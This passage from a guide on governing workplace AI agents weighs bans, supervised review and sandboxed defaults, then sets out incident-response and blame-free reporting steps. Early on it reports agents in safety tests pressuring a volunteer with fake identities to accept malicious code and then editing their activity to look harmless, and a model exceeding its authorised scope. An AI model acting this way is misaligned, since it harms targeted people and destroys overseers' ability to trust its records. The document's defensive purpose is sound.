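Recent model behaviour supports this argument. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

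*Cyber roundup* (2026), published by the accountancy body ICAEW, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents targeted real people and organisations. Agents created fake online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. After people raised the alarm, agents edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless. Most of this behaviour involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

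Neither case shows what the analyst's agent would do. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The institute had switched off misuse safeguards and let the agents use the open internet, and it emphasised that ordinary users might not see the same behaviour. But both cases weaken the assumption that a more capable model will respect limits better.

The main objection to a ban is that staff may use AI tools without approval, which is known as shadow AI. The Pave survey found that some employees in non-technical jobs already build their own work apps with AI. A company can block an AI website on its own computers, but an analyst can still export a customer list and upload it to a personal account at home. The company would then have no logs, no control over the connectors and no way to stop the agent. The survey did not compare companies with and without a ban, so it cannot show how many employees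 would break one. A ban is more likely to work if staff have another way to do the work, such as a colleague who can run the query quickly.

#### The case for supervised access

People who understand the systems can catch problems that the employee and the agent both miss. At Thoughtworks, engineers spotted a service account with far too many permissions before anyone ran the code. In the UK tests, the volunteer who maintained the software project detected the malicious code. ITPro's *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them* includes a practitioner's advice that someone competent should sign off all AI-generated code before release.

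The difficulty with specialist review is the time it takes. If 60 employees each produce two scripts or small apps a week and a specialist needs half an hour to review each one, the reviews take 60 hours a week, which is more than one and a half full-time jobs. If only one item in ten needs a specialist, they take six hours.

These numbers are invented, but professional developers face the same problem. Vyskočil and colleagues cite a study of more than 33,000 code changes written by agents, which found that proper review requires increasing human effort. The company may therefore save the analyst's time by using up an engineer's time. A long review queue also gives staff a reason to avoid review, or reviewers a reason to rush.

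#### The case for wide access with safe defaults

If the organisation limits what an agent can reach, it does not need to rely on every employee or reviewer making the right decision. Staff can experiment freely in a workspace that contains no live records and cannot send data out. They also have less reason to use a personal account, because the approved tool is the easiest one to open.

Vyskočil and colleagues make this argument for software development. They think step-by-step approval works only while the user pays close attention, and they expect most developers to eventually give in and choose "allow all". They prefer to let the agent work uninterrupted in an isolated environment.

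The NCSC has proposed something similar for AI-generated apps, with hosting that protects a company's data even if the code is poor. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, imagines AI-written software eventually being more tightly restricted by default than today's best products. He presented this as a possibility to work towards, so a wholesaler cannot assume its app builder already provides it.

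Office work is harder to isolate than programming. A developer's agent can often work on a copy of the code, while a recruiter's agent may need her real mailbox and calendar. Vyskočil and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently safe environment is not yet feasible for general-purpose agents. Safe defaults therefore protect best in self-contained work, such as calculations on a copied spreadsheet, and least when an agent acts on someone's behalf across many live systems.

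The wholesaler can set different policies for different jobs. It can forbid any session that combines customer records, outside text and a way to send data. It can reserve its specialists for live changes, new add-ons and published apps, and let staff do the rest in a restricted workspace. IT must maintain that workspace properly, because a wrong default setting would affect everyone who uses it.

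### Responding to a suspected incident

Suppose the analyst sees in the agent's activity record that it uploaded a file to an unfamiliar address. She does not know what the file contained or whether the upload succeeded. She should call IT at once and leave the investigation to them.

#### 1. Stop the agent

The analyst presses the stop button, but a script may keep running after the agent stops, as one did in ChatGPT's add-on for Google Sheets, so IT should also disconnect the workspace from the network, suspend the agent's account and cancel any scheduled jobs. If the agent ran on the analyst's own computer, she should disconnect it from the network but leave it switched on, because turning it off can erase evidence held in memory.

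The person on call needs the authority to do this without asking a manager. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

Nobody should ask the agent to repair the damage. It may still be following the attacker's instructions, and any further action could overwrite evidence.

#### 2. Keep the logs

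IT saves the conversation, the activity record and the relevant logs from the database, file storage and network. It also keeps the web page, message or skill that may have caused the incident. The analyst writes down when the session started, what she asked for and which prompts she approved.

She should not delete the suspicious file or tidy up the folder. If data is still leaving, IT should cut off access before collecting the remaining records.

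#### 3. Revoke credentials

IT cancels every password, key, token and logged-in session that the agent used or could have read. Changing a password may leave existing sessions and connectors active, so IT has to end those separately.

This step is much quicker if the agent had its own account. If it used the analyst's browser profile, IT has to deal with her email, the customer system, the shared drive and any other site where she was signed in.

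#### 4. Establish what the agent read or sent

The investigators need a list of everything the agent could reach and a list of what the logs show it opened, changed or sent. If the logs are incomplete, the company may have to treat everything the agent could reach as compromised.

In August 2026, someone used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Beacon, which makes customer-record software for charities, and probably downloaded a copy of the whole customer database. ICAEW reports that Beacon did not expect to be able to identify exactly which data the intruder had accessed, so it told its customers to assume that all their data had been downloaded. The published account does not involve an AI agent, but an organisation would face the same problem if an agent leaked its data.

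With good logs, the wholesaler could contact 240 customers instead of 4,800. Giving the agent only those 240 records would have the same effect even without logs, because the agent could not have sent the other 4,560.

#### 5. Restore

IT first removes the cause of the incident, because the agent may otherwise do the same thing again. It then looks for changes that would let an attacker back in, such as a new sharing link, an email forwarding rule, an extra user account or a newly installed skill. It restores the affected records only after these steps, using a backup made before the incident and keeping legitimate changes that colleagues have made since.

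The analyst can help here by checking several customers she knows. She may notice a wrong status that looks valid to IT.

#### 6. Notify

Under UK GDPR, the wholesaler must report a personal data breach to the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It can send an initial report and add details later. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It should therefore bring in its data protection lead while IT is still investigating.

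The company may also need to contact its insurer, the AI vendor and any business whose data was involved. If the agent acted on someone else's website, the owner needs to know what it did. The NCSC recommends making an agent's traffic easy to identify as the company's, so that a site owner who notices the problem first can get in touch.

A company should practise these six steps before it needs them. In a one-hour exercise with an invented leak, it can discover that nobody knows how to export the agent's record, or that the only person who can suspend the agent's account is on holiday.

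### Reporting without blame

The analyst may be the only person who knows something went wrong. Automatic monitoring may not flag an email from an authorised account to a plausible address, but she knows she never asked for it.

She also has reasons to keep quiet. She may have clicked "Allow" on the action that caused the leak or used a tool that IT had not approved. If she expects a disciplinary hearing, she may spend a day trying to fix the problem herself, and the agent's credentials could stay active during that time. She might also delete the conversation, which is the best record of what happened.

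Punishing the employee would often be unfair as well as unwise. In Yan's experiment, people approved many unnecessary actions even when the prompts described them plainly. An employer that gives staff powerful agents and confusing prompts shares responsibility for the result.

The company should promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report promptly, including one made with an unapproved tool. If the promise excluded unapproved tools, the employees who use them, whose work is hardest for the company to see, would have the strongest reason to hide an incident. The company would still discipline employees for deliberate theft and concealment.

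Staff should be able to report a suspicion before they can prove it, by phone or with a button, without having to describe the problem in technical terms. IT should then tell them what it found, even if there was no incident, because staff who never hear back may stop reporting.
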